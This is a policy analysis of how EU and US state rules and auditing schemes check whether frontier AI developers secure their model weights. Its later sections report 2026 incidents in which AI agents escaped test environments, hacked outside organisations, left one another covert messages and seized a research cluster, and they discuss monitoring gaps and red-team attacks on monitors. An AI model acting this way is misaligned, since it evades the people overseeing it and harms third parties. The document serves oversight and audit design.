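The defence department's AI framework, once it exists, will cover only what the department acquires. The EU, California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers directly, whether or not they sell to governments. All four expect the largest developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, including the theft of model weights, and to follow what they wrote. Only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check this every year, starting in 2028.

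### The EU code of practice

Article 17 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. The Act also places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means being among the most capable available. Article 55 requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks and to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack, but it doesn't define "adequate". In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out one way for these companies to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other means.

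The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

Each signatory to the code writes a framework that describes its risk levels, the protections it will add at each level and who is responsible for them. Under Measure 1.3, it must assess the framework at least every 12 months, counting from the day it puts the model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident. The assessment covers adequacy, meaning whether the measures suit the company's current models and its plans for the next 12 months. It also covers adherence, for which the company lists each time it broke its own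 framework, explains why, and writes a plan if it might do so again. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, the code sets a maximum interval for these checks, but the company can still do them itself.

Measure 6.1 of the EU code of practice requires a signatory to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. This is an improvement on ISO/IEC 27001, under which a company can be certified without naming an attacker. The code doesn't explicitly require the goal to include foreign intelligence services, though a company with one of the world's best models would struggle to explain why it didn't expect them. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how far their measures align with guidance such as RAND's report on securing model weights,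 which covers state attackers.

Measure 6.2 requires the company to choose protections that meet the goal. An appendix lists them, including a register of every place where the weights are stored, encryption, and defences against a model that tries to copy itself out. The company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office. It can also add protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. For example, if a training run lasts four months and the company expects the model to become useful to bioweapon makers in the third, it could start with ordinary access limits and have its strictest defences running by the end of the second. Adding protections in stages saves money and spares researchers some inconvenience, but it relies on a good forecast, and a thief who copies the weaker early model can carry on training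 it.

The commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers retired models too. However, it exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is sensible, since few thieves would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. But the code doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is worse at most things but better at one dangerous task, and a lenient reading would leave the more dangerous model unprotected.

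Appendix 4.5 covers assurance, or how the company checks whether its defences work. Its measures include regular simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, tests of staff integrity, and intrusion-detection software with a team to respond to alerts. It also calls for independent external security reviews where internal expertise is inadequate. The company is the first to judge whether its expertise is adequate, so a large developer with a strong security team could go for years without an outside review. Even excellent engineers could all overlook the same problem, such as forgotten accounts.

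The code also encourages internal audit. It presumes that a company has allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, someone such as a head of internal audit reports to the board on whether risk management is adequate. Schuett proposed much the same for frontier developers in 2023. Companies can satisfy this part of the code in other ways, so it does not require them to have internal auditors.

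A signatory sends the AI Office its full framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, although the Office can allow a short delay. It generally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months. Each report describes the Security Goal and the defences, and includes any outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Only national security law can justify redactions. But these documents are mostly the company's own account, so the AI Office needs staff who can judge their quality. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

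### Signatories and enforcement in the EU

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply that month, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). It can also demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These powers allow an outside examination of any provider, whether or not it has signed the code, but they don't schedule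 one.

By mid-October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such tests because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, but signing it can't extend the Act's scope. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might also find it hard to punish a developer that lost the weights of an unreleased model, which may be the most valuable weights it has.

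### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House then passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model above the threshold would have to report serious incidents but wouldn't need an auditor, even though its weights might be just as dangerous if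 stolen. A company that built a very capable model with fewer operations than the threshold would not be covered by the Act, whatever its revenue.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish a report on each new model, and make no misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. The Act doesn't mention computer security experts, although they would be more useful for examining the research cluster.

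The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. These limits resemble the clean room that Gomez and colleagues proposed. It is less clear whether access to "materials" includes a right to test live systems. An auditor could reasonably ask for the list of accounts on the cluster, but might have to negotiate permission to try sending a dummy file out of the network.

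The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The report names the people involved, discloses their conflicts of interest, and describes the methods used and the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The description of methods could be one of the more useful parts, because it can show whether the auditors took the account list from the cluster or only read the access policy.

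Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Law firms' summaries differ on whether these officials can also see the full report. The enacted text lets them request access only "with redactions", so they cannot demand the full version. The disagreement may come from another section, which exempts unredacted audit reports in the officials' possession from freedom of information requests. That exemption would protect a full copy that officials obtained by other means, perhaps in a lawsuit, but it doesn't entitle them to one.

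Developers can redact whatever is necessary to protect their cybersecurity, so findings about weight security are among those that regulators are least likely to read. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, but a regulator might still learn only that two pages about access controls are missing, and not that 19 accounts could reach the weights when the limit was 12. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of open weaknesses would help attackers, and government agencies get hacked too. But under the EU code, officials receive unredacted documents through a secure channel, so developers can publish a redacted version and still give the regulator the full one.

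The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. Violations include a company skipping the audit or failing to follow its own framework. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million.

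Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its newest model until someone was hurt. The EU code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

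### Whether a weak framework can pass

The Illinois framework must describe the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased model weights" probably includes the weights of models that customers can use online but not download. The Act doesn't say how good the practices have to be.

Suppose two developers write frameworks. The first developer promises that no more than 12 people can read its weights, that two people approve every copy leaving the cluster, and that access expires after 90 days. Its auditor counts 19 accounts and reports a deviation. The second developer promises "industry-standard measures appropriate to the risk". Its auditor finds 60 people with access and no alarm on outgoing data, but has no clear commitment to compare this with and could conclude that the company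 has substantially complied. The more careful company gets the worse report and runs a greater risk of a fine, so its lawyers have good reason to recommend vaguer wording next year.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this objection to California's law, which has a very similar list of framework topics. The group argues that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a promise just by publishing a new policy. In Illinois, it would have 30 days to publish the change and a justification, which is a fairly light burden.

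The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, even if the developer has broken none of its promises. If nobody at the company regularly checks who has access, an honest auditor would have to report that. The developer's framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If it names ISO/IEC 27001, the auditor can ask for the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. Customers, journalists and rivals can compare the published frameworks, and the Act bans materially misleading statements about following them.

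The assessment of internal controls is the best part of this reply. Public comparison is much weaker for security than for, say, tests of a model's knowledge of biology, because a developer can redact the details of its defences. The audit should make specific promises harder to break and may embarrass a company that has no working process. But none of this sets a minimum level of protection, so a company that openly promises little and delivers it can still pass. The remedy is to put a level of protection in the law, as an earlier bill did.

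### How the audit duty reached Illinois

That bill was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Much of its audit clause reappears in Illinois, including the auditor's access to unredacted material, the assessment of internal controls, the lead auditor's signature and the requirement to keep the report for five years after a model is withdrawn.

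The Illinois version omits two important provisions of SB 1047. The first would have let the attorney general read the unredacted audit report on request. The second would have required reasonable protection against theft and misuse, appropriate to the risks, including those from sophisticated attackers. Under that rule, an auditor could have failed the second company above for letting 60 people access the weights, regardless of the commitments in its framework.

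Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones caused harm. He then convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener tried again with SB 53, which in July 2025 still required yearly audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote in September.

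California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, review it every year and follow it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must cover governance, cybersecurity practices and the use of recognised standards, and companies can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Developers must disclose what part outside evaluators played in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that without outside verification, the state would probably enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for the security of model weights, because outsiders would see few signs that a company had broken its commitments, and the attorney general would probably depend on a whistleblower.

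Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York is a good example. Early drafts of its RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. The version they passed still required reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them, but the law does not require independent audits.

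### California's proposal for evaluators inside developers

In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from several tests over the summer, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, published in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), propose that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and that companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom had also recently signed laws on independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

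On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would turn much of this into law. The *ASSURE Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators" who would oversee large frontier developers. They would work inside the company, whereas in Illinois the developer hires an auditor for a yearly audit. An embedded evaluator might notice the first forgotten account on the cluster in May, while a yearly auditor could miss it until the following January.

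That depends on whether the evaluators look at security at all. The office's summary emphasises catastrophic risk and doesn't mention model weights, but AB 1 amends SB 53, whose frameworks already cover protecting them. Foreign intelligence services would also have reason to recruit embedded evaluators, so the state would need to vet the evaluators at least as carefully as the developer vets its own researchers.

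AB 1 would widen the law's reach by classing any developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development as large. Low revenue would no longer exempt such a company from the strictest rules. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the computing threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, matching the EU's. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also expand the definition of an incident, because it was unclear whether the escapes of the past summer had met SB 53's threshold.

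The state could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A companion bill, SB 27, would require independently verified monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power among safety, research and customers.

Mowshowitz supports AB 1 but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. He anticipates the complaint that such laws favour the leading companies over their rivals, and replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to those companies. His reply is convincing on the embedded evaluators, although the $100 million test could also cover a challenger that is spending heavily to catch up.

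| Law or code | Who must comply | Subject of the check | Who checks | How often | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Whether the framework is adequate and the company follows it | The company, with outside security reviews where its own expertise is inadequate | At least every 12 months | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
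| Illinois Act | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | An independent auditor hired by the developer | Yearly from 2028 | The framework, a summary of the audit findings and a redacted audit report |
| California SB 53 | Same thresholds as Illinois | The developer's own framework | The developer | Yearly | The framework and model reports, with redactions |
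| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers, much as in California | The developer's own framework | The developer, under a state office | Yearly | The framework and model reports, with redactions |
| California AB 1, proposed | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Catastrophic risks and compliance | Evaluators assigned by the state | Continuously | The framework, as under SB 53 |

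Congress could stop the state audits before they begin. CSIS, a Washington research institute, says in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years after enactment. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. If it became law in 2027, the override would still apply in January 2028, when the Illinois audits are due to start. The Illinois Act already lets developers comply with a federal law on incident reporting instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois Act. Congress could override that condition along with the rest of the Act.

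## How deep and how often frontier developers would need to be audited

If Congress allows it, the yearly Illinois audit will compare a developer's security with the promises in its own framework. Judging whether the model weights are safe also requires knowing which attackers the defences can stop and how thoroughly the auditors checked. Researchers have proposed a scale for each.

### RAND's five security levels

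In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. It defines five security levels, each of which should probably stop attacks up to the matching class.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs |
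| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, attack exercises by an elite outside team |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
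| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Buildings, hardware and staff that take years to prepare |

RAND based the scale partly on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier AI companies. The interviews helped RAND estimate which attackers could use each method of stealing weights. RAND generally put the safeguard against a method in the lowest level whose attackers could use that method, and each level also includes everything in the levels below. Level 3 has a firmer basis than level 5 because the experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states. RAND also warns that its estimates may be too low because most advanced state attacks never become public.

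Even a high level leaves some risk, which grows with the number of attacks. If a developer's defences stop nine attacks out of ten, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent attacks will succeed (1 − 0.9^10).

Others have since built on the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns level 5 into 43 controls, written as an overlay on the US government's general catalogue of security controls, with the goal of reaching that level of security by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because developers have to plan those years ahead. RAND extended the scale to algorithmic insights in July 2026. At the top two levels, a developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel, remote work and communication, which few AI companies would readily accept.

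Developers have said less about which level they meet. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is roughly RAND's level 3, but it promises less protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended levels 2 to 4 for models that reach certain danger thresholds, but didn't claim that Google met them. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave only the speaker's own estimate, because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". By December 2026 there was no obvious public case of an outside auditor confirming a frontier developer's RAND level.

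An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't show a company's security level either. RAND explains that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own needs, so organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security. The invented 400-employee company from earlier has several level 3 measures, such as two-person approval for copying the weights. But it falls short of level 3 because its 12 authorised readers can open the weights directly and no outside team has tried to steal them. It could get the same certificate whether or not it met level 3.

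CMMC, the stricter American defence scheme, doesn't settle the question either. RAND's level 3 benchmark has about 40 items, and the 110 requirements behind CMMC level 2 make up only one of them.

RAND says its list of measures is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that deciding whether a real system meets it is difficult and even controversial. An auditor who ticked off every measure would show that the measures exist, but would need other evidence to predict whether they would stop a criminal syndicate.

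### Four levels of assurance

A developer can have strong defences but little evidence for them, so Brundage and colleagues grade the evidence separately from the defences. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | What auditors can see | Scope | Reliance on the company's word | Length and cost |
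|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The model through its interface, some internal documents, a few key staff | One AI system | Heavy | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | One or more systems and wider company practices | Less, but auditors assume the samples are representative | Months, $1 million or more |
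| AAL-3, high | The internals of every model, training data, any process or decision | The whole company | Little, but auditors assume their monitoring works | Several years, several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice site inspections | The whole company, even if it tries to deceive | Almost none | Continuous, several million dollars a year |

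The two higher levels depend on technology that isn't ready. AAL-3 auditors, for example, would need to account for how the company uses its computing power to rule out a hidden training run, and this is hard to do reliably. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an evaluator examine a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use. AAL-4 would also need hardware that can prove what it has run, and several independent teams of auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

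For now they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-1 matches the best existing practice, so companies can start immediately. It is also cheaper, which makes sense where a mistake would do less harm. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on how to protect trade secrets.

AAL-1 audits are too shallow to assess the risk of weight theft. The auditors mostly test one model through its interface, and they can't detect gaps between what the developer's documents say and what its staff do. They could spend three weeks asking the model for help with cyberattacks without learning that 19 accounts can copy its weights. AAL-2 auditors can find basic failures of security controls in the areas they sample, so AAL-2 is the lowest level at which outsiders can learn much about whether the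 weights are safe.

An AAL-2 audit costs far more than certification, but a frontier developer could easily afford either. At the highest daily rate IT Governance gives, the standard 15-day certification audit would cost €21,000.

### From reading documents to attacking the system

Suppose the invented company promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights that leaves its research cluster. An auditor can read the policy to confirm that the rule exists, and check a few completed approval forms for evidence that staff follow it. This takes about an hour and reveals little confidential information.

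An interview might reveal practices that no written policy mentions, such as two friends on the night shift approving each other's requests without reading them. But staff can only report what they know, and they may keep quiet if their manager is in the room.

To test the control itself, the auditor asks a researcher to request a copy of a dummy file with only one approval. If the system releases the file, the control has failed, regardless of the written policy. If it refuses, the auditor has good evidence that the control works for that route out of the cluster, but not for others. For example, a nightly backup may copy everything to a second building without any approval.

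In a permitted attack, the company authorises skilled people to try to get the file out any way they can, within agreed limits. They aren't restricted to testing particular controls, so they may well find the backup. They may also combine several weaknesses that a control-by-control audit would record as minor. A permitted attack costs more than the other methods and can disrupt the business. A failed attack is also hard to interpret, because the attackers may have been unlucky or not skilled enough.

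### Threat-led penetration tests in EU finance

EU financial regulators already require this kind of simulated attack. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they select firms whose failure would do serious damage, and each must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The test imitates the attackers most likely to target that firm.

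A small control team inside the firm prepares the test, and the authority approves its scope. The firm's defenders don't know about the test. An outside intelligence company then studies who might attack the firm and writes realistic scenarios, such as one in which a criminal group tries to divert payments. The testers attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them help, such as an ordinary employee's login, so that the test also reaches the inner defences.

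After the test, the attackers and defenders review the events together, and the firm writes a plan to fix what went wrong. The authority confirms that the firm carried out the test properly, even if the attackers succeeded. Firms can use their own testers under certain conditions, but they must use outside testers for every third test, and the most significant banks must use them every time.

An AI developer could use the same procedure with little change. The intelligence company might describe a foreign service that recruits a researcher, and the control team could give the testers a researcher's account. The testers would try to take a dummy file stored beside the weights, so nobody would need to move the real weights. At the invented company, the security team chose the file and the time when it tested its own alarm. A threat-led test would show whether anyone responds to an unexpected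 attack outside working hours.

The testers' resources limit what the result can prove. Ten people working for three months resemble the third class of attacker on RAND's scale. If they fail, that is decent evidence that the developer meets level 3, but little evidence that it could stop a state agency with 100 people working for a year.

A test on live systems could also interrupt an expensive training run. European banks run a similar risk with their payment systems, and the control team can stop a test that threatens real damage. The three-year interval is harder to justify for a developer, because its research cluster may be rebuilt several times between tests.

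### How long a failure can stay hidden

Suppose a control fails at a random moment and only an audit can reveal the failure. If audits are evenly spaced and never miss it, the failure goes undetected for half the interval between audits on average. That is six months with yearly audits and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

Auditors who rely on samples do miss faults. If each audit has a chance P of finding the fault, there are on average (1 − P)/P unsuccessful audits before the successful one, and each adds another T. The average duration is therefore

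T/2 + T(1 − P)/P

Suppose a software update gives 2 per cent of a large developer's accounts access they shouldn't have. An auditor who samples 25 accounts has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If audits take place at intervals of T and each draws a new sample, they would take about 2T on average to detect the problem.

| Interval between audits | Average duration if every audit finds the fault | Average duration if each audit has a 40 per cent chance |
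|---|---|---|
| Three years | 18 months | 6 years |
| One year | 6 months | 2 years |
| Three months | About 6 weeks | 6 months |
| One month | About 2 weeks | 2 months |
| One day | 12 hours | 2 days |

Auditors also find faults sooner if they spread the same amount of sampling over more frequent audits. An auditor who samples 100 accounts once a year has an 87 per cent chance of finding the fault at each audit, so the fault lasts about eight months on average. If the auditor samples 25 accounts every quarter instead, it lasts about six months.

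These figures assume that the company never finds the fault itself, which is too pessimistic if its internal checks work. But failures don't always happen at random times. A company that tidies up before each visit and lets its controls slip afterwards could leave a fault in place for nearly the whole interval. Unannounced visits would help prevent this.

Audits cannot realistically be frequent enough to catch a theft of model weights in progress, since an intruder may need only hours to copy them. Frequent audits can reduce the number of days on which a company is vulnerable, but the company still needs its own systems to detect intrusions.

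### Reviews after changes, and findings that lapse

Auditing everything every month would be wasteful, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and general security once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident could trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as system settings, and send an alert when they differ from what the auditors approved.

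Findings would also carry conditions. For example, an auditor might report that only 12 accounts can read the weights, and add that the finding lapses as soon as the company opens another cluster, changes its login system or moves the weights, even if the next full audit is months away. The company would have to tell the auditor about such changes in advance. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, by contrast, normally stays valid after such a change while the certification body decides what to do.

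The hard part is deciding which changes should require a new audit. Financial auditors have accepted ways of judging whether an error is large enough to matter, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. A company would never have a valid audit if every software update invalidated the findings, but letting the company alone decide which changes are important would allow it to avoid reviews by calling each one minor.

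Automated checks have weaknesses too. As with FedRAMP 20x, the software can check only the systems it is connected to. Someone also has to act on the alerts, and people who get too many false alarms learn to ignore alerts.

### What a yearly audit could have caught in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a closed environment during cybersecurity tests. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws and coordinated by leaving one another messages. The first such message dates from 12 May, and one OpenAI team saw some of this activity later that month. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the intrusion came on 19 July.

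That period lasted 68 days. A yearly audit on a randomly chosen day would have had a 19 per cent chance of falling within it, and a quarterly audit about 75 per cent. Auditors who came during those days would still have had to look in the right place.

A yearly audit probably wouldn't have found the unknown flaws, but it could have found the gap in monitoring if the gap already existed when the auditors came. OpenAI had software that read its models' reasoning and flagged signs of misconduct, but it didn't run this software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor could have found the gap by asking for a list of everywhere powerful models run and checking which places had monitoring.

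A review triggered by an incident would have had a better chance, but very little time. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents had overloaded an internal service. The people in charge didn't know about the messages that another team had seen in May. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Outside reviewers who interviewed both teams might have made the connection, but probably not within three days. Such a trigger would therefore work only if the tests stayed paused until the review ended.

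Anthropic's cases had a simpler cause, a misunderstanding about internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which the company's models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside testing company. Both companies believed that it had no internet access, and Anthropic told the models so in its instructions. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found all three in late July when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure.

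In this case, the choice of audit method would have mattered more than the frequency of audits. Document reviews and interviews would have confirmed the mistaken belief, because everyone involved held it. Sampling the records would hardly have helped either. Anthropic found the incidents in 6 of 141,006 test runs, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. An auditor who tried to open an ordinary website from a test machine would have found the problem in a minute.

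Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the large programme the company started in April to strengthen its security missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A yearly audit with the same scope would have missed them too.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that it was discovered only in August, about seven months later, which is slightly longer than the average delay under a yearly audit that misses nothing. SecurityWeek adds that Anthropic found the missing records while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and was preparing to investigate. The request for records therefore turned up something that Anthropic's own review had missed, before METR began investigating.

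Both companies have since moved towards continuous checks. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has built software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. An auditor could test these measures fairly cheaply by setting off an alarm without warning and timing the response.

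### The outside reviews that developers have had

Since 2025, several frontier developers have let outsiders other than their certification and SOC 2 auditors examine non-public systems or information. METR did much of the published work.

Two exercises on the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents came closest to permitted attacks. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The developers presumably already had security staff looking for such weaknesses, so this is good evidence that even a very small outside team can find some that internal staff miss.

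Other reviews examined a developer's arguments. METR (2025) read unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. So an outside reviewer can publish an unwelcome conclusion about a company that controls its access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider study that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing, at least on a small scale.

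The July incident led to a review at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators worked there for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice when the first data proved too limited. A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators had to analyse the records with one of the models involved in the misconduct. That is a serious weakness if the model might protect itself or its fellow agents.

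OpenAI also asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the early signs in May and most of the following week, when the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The narrower period was reasonable for the investigators' purpose, which was to understand how the models behaved, but the missing week may matter more for the security of weights. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its own account, but that is different from an independent report.

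In Brundage and colleagues' terms, these reviews combined some of the access of AAL-2 with the short visits of AAL-1. They also mostly concerned what a developer's own models might do. METR's public list contains no test of whether a criminal group or a foreign state could steal the weights. Developers pay security firms to attack their systems, but they usually share the results only with customers or with no one.

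### Whether auditors would help thieves

Developers can reasonably object that every outsider with deep access gives thieves another way in. METR had two security incidents in 2026. METR (2026) reports that in March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models from a server one of its researchers had set up, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first because its normal work also involves heavy use and many strange error messages.

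In May, other attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, a bug exposed a database that mistakenly included some sensitive model data. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers never used it. METR has a SOC 2 type 1 report, which covers only the design of controls on a single date.

Neither incident exposed model weights, and METR doesn't list weights among the kinds of data it holds. Its most sensitive category includes details of model architecture and training, which thieves also want. An auditor who works for three developers could reveal one company's methods to another without copying any files.

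Safeguards can partly protect the confidential information that auditors see. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes hardware login keys, approved devices and rules that let researchers see records only from models they are authorised to study. Brundage and colleagues suggest using clean rooms, giving auditors monitored devices and having different people examine different parts, so that nobody learns everything. An AI system could summarise information too sensitive to show auditors, though they would then have to trust the summary.

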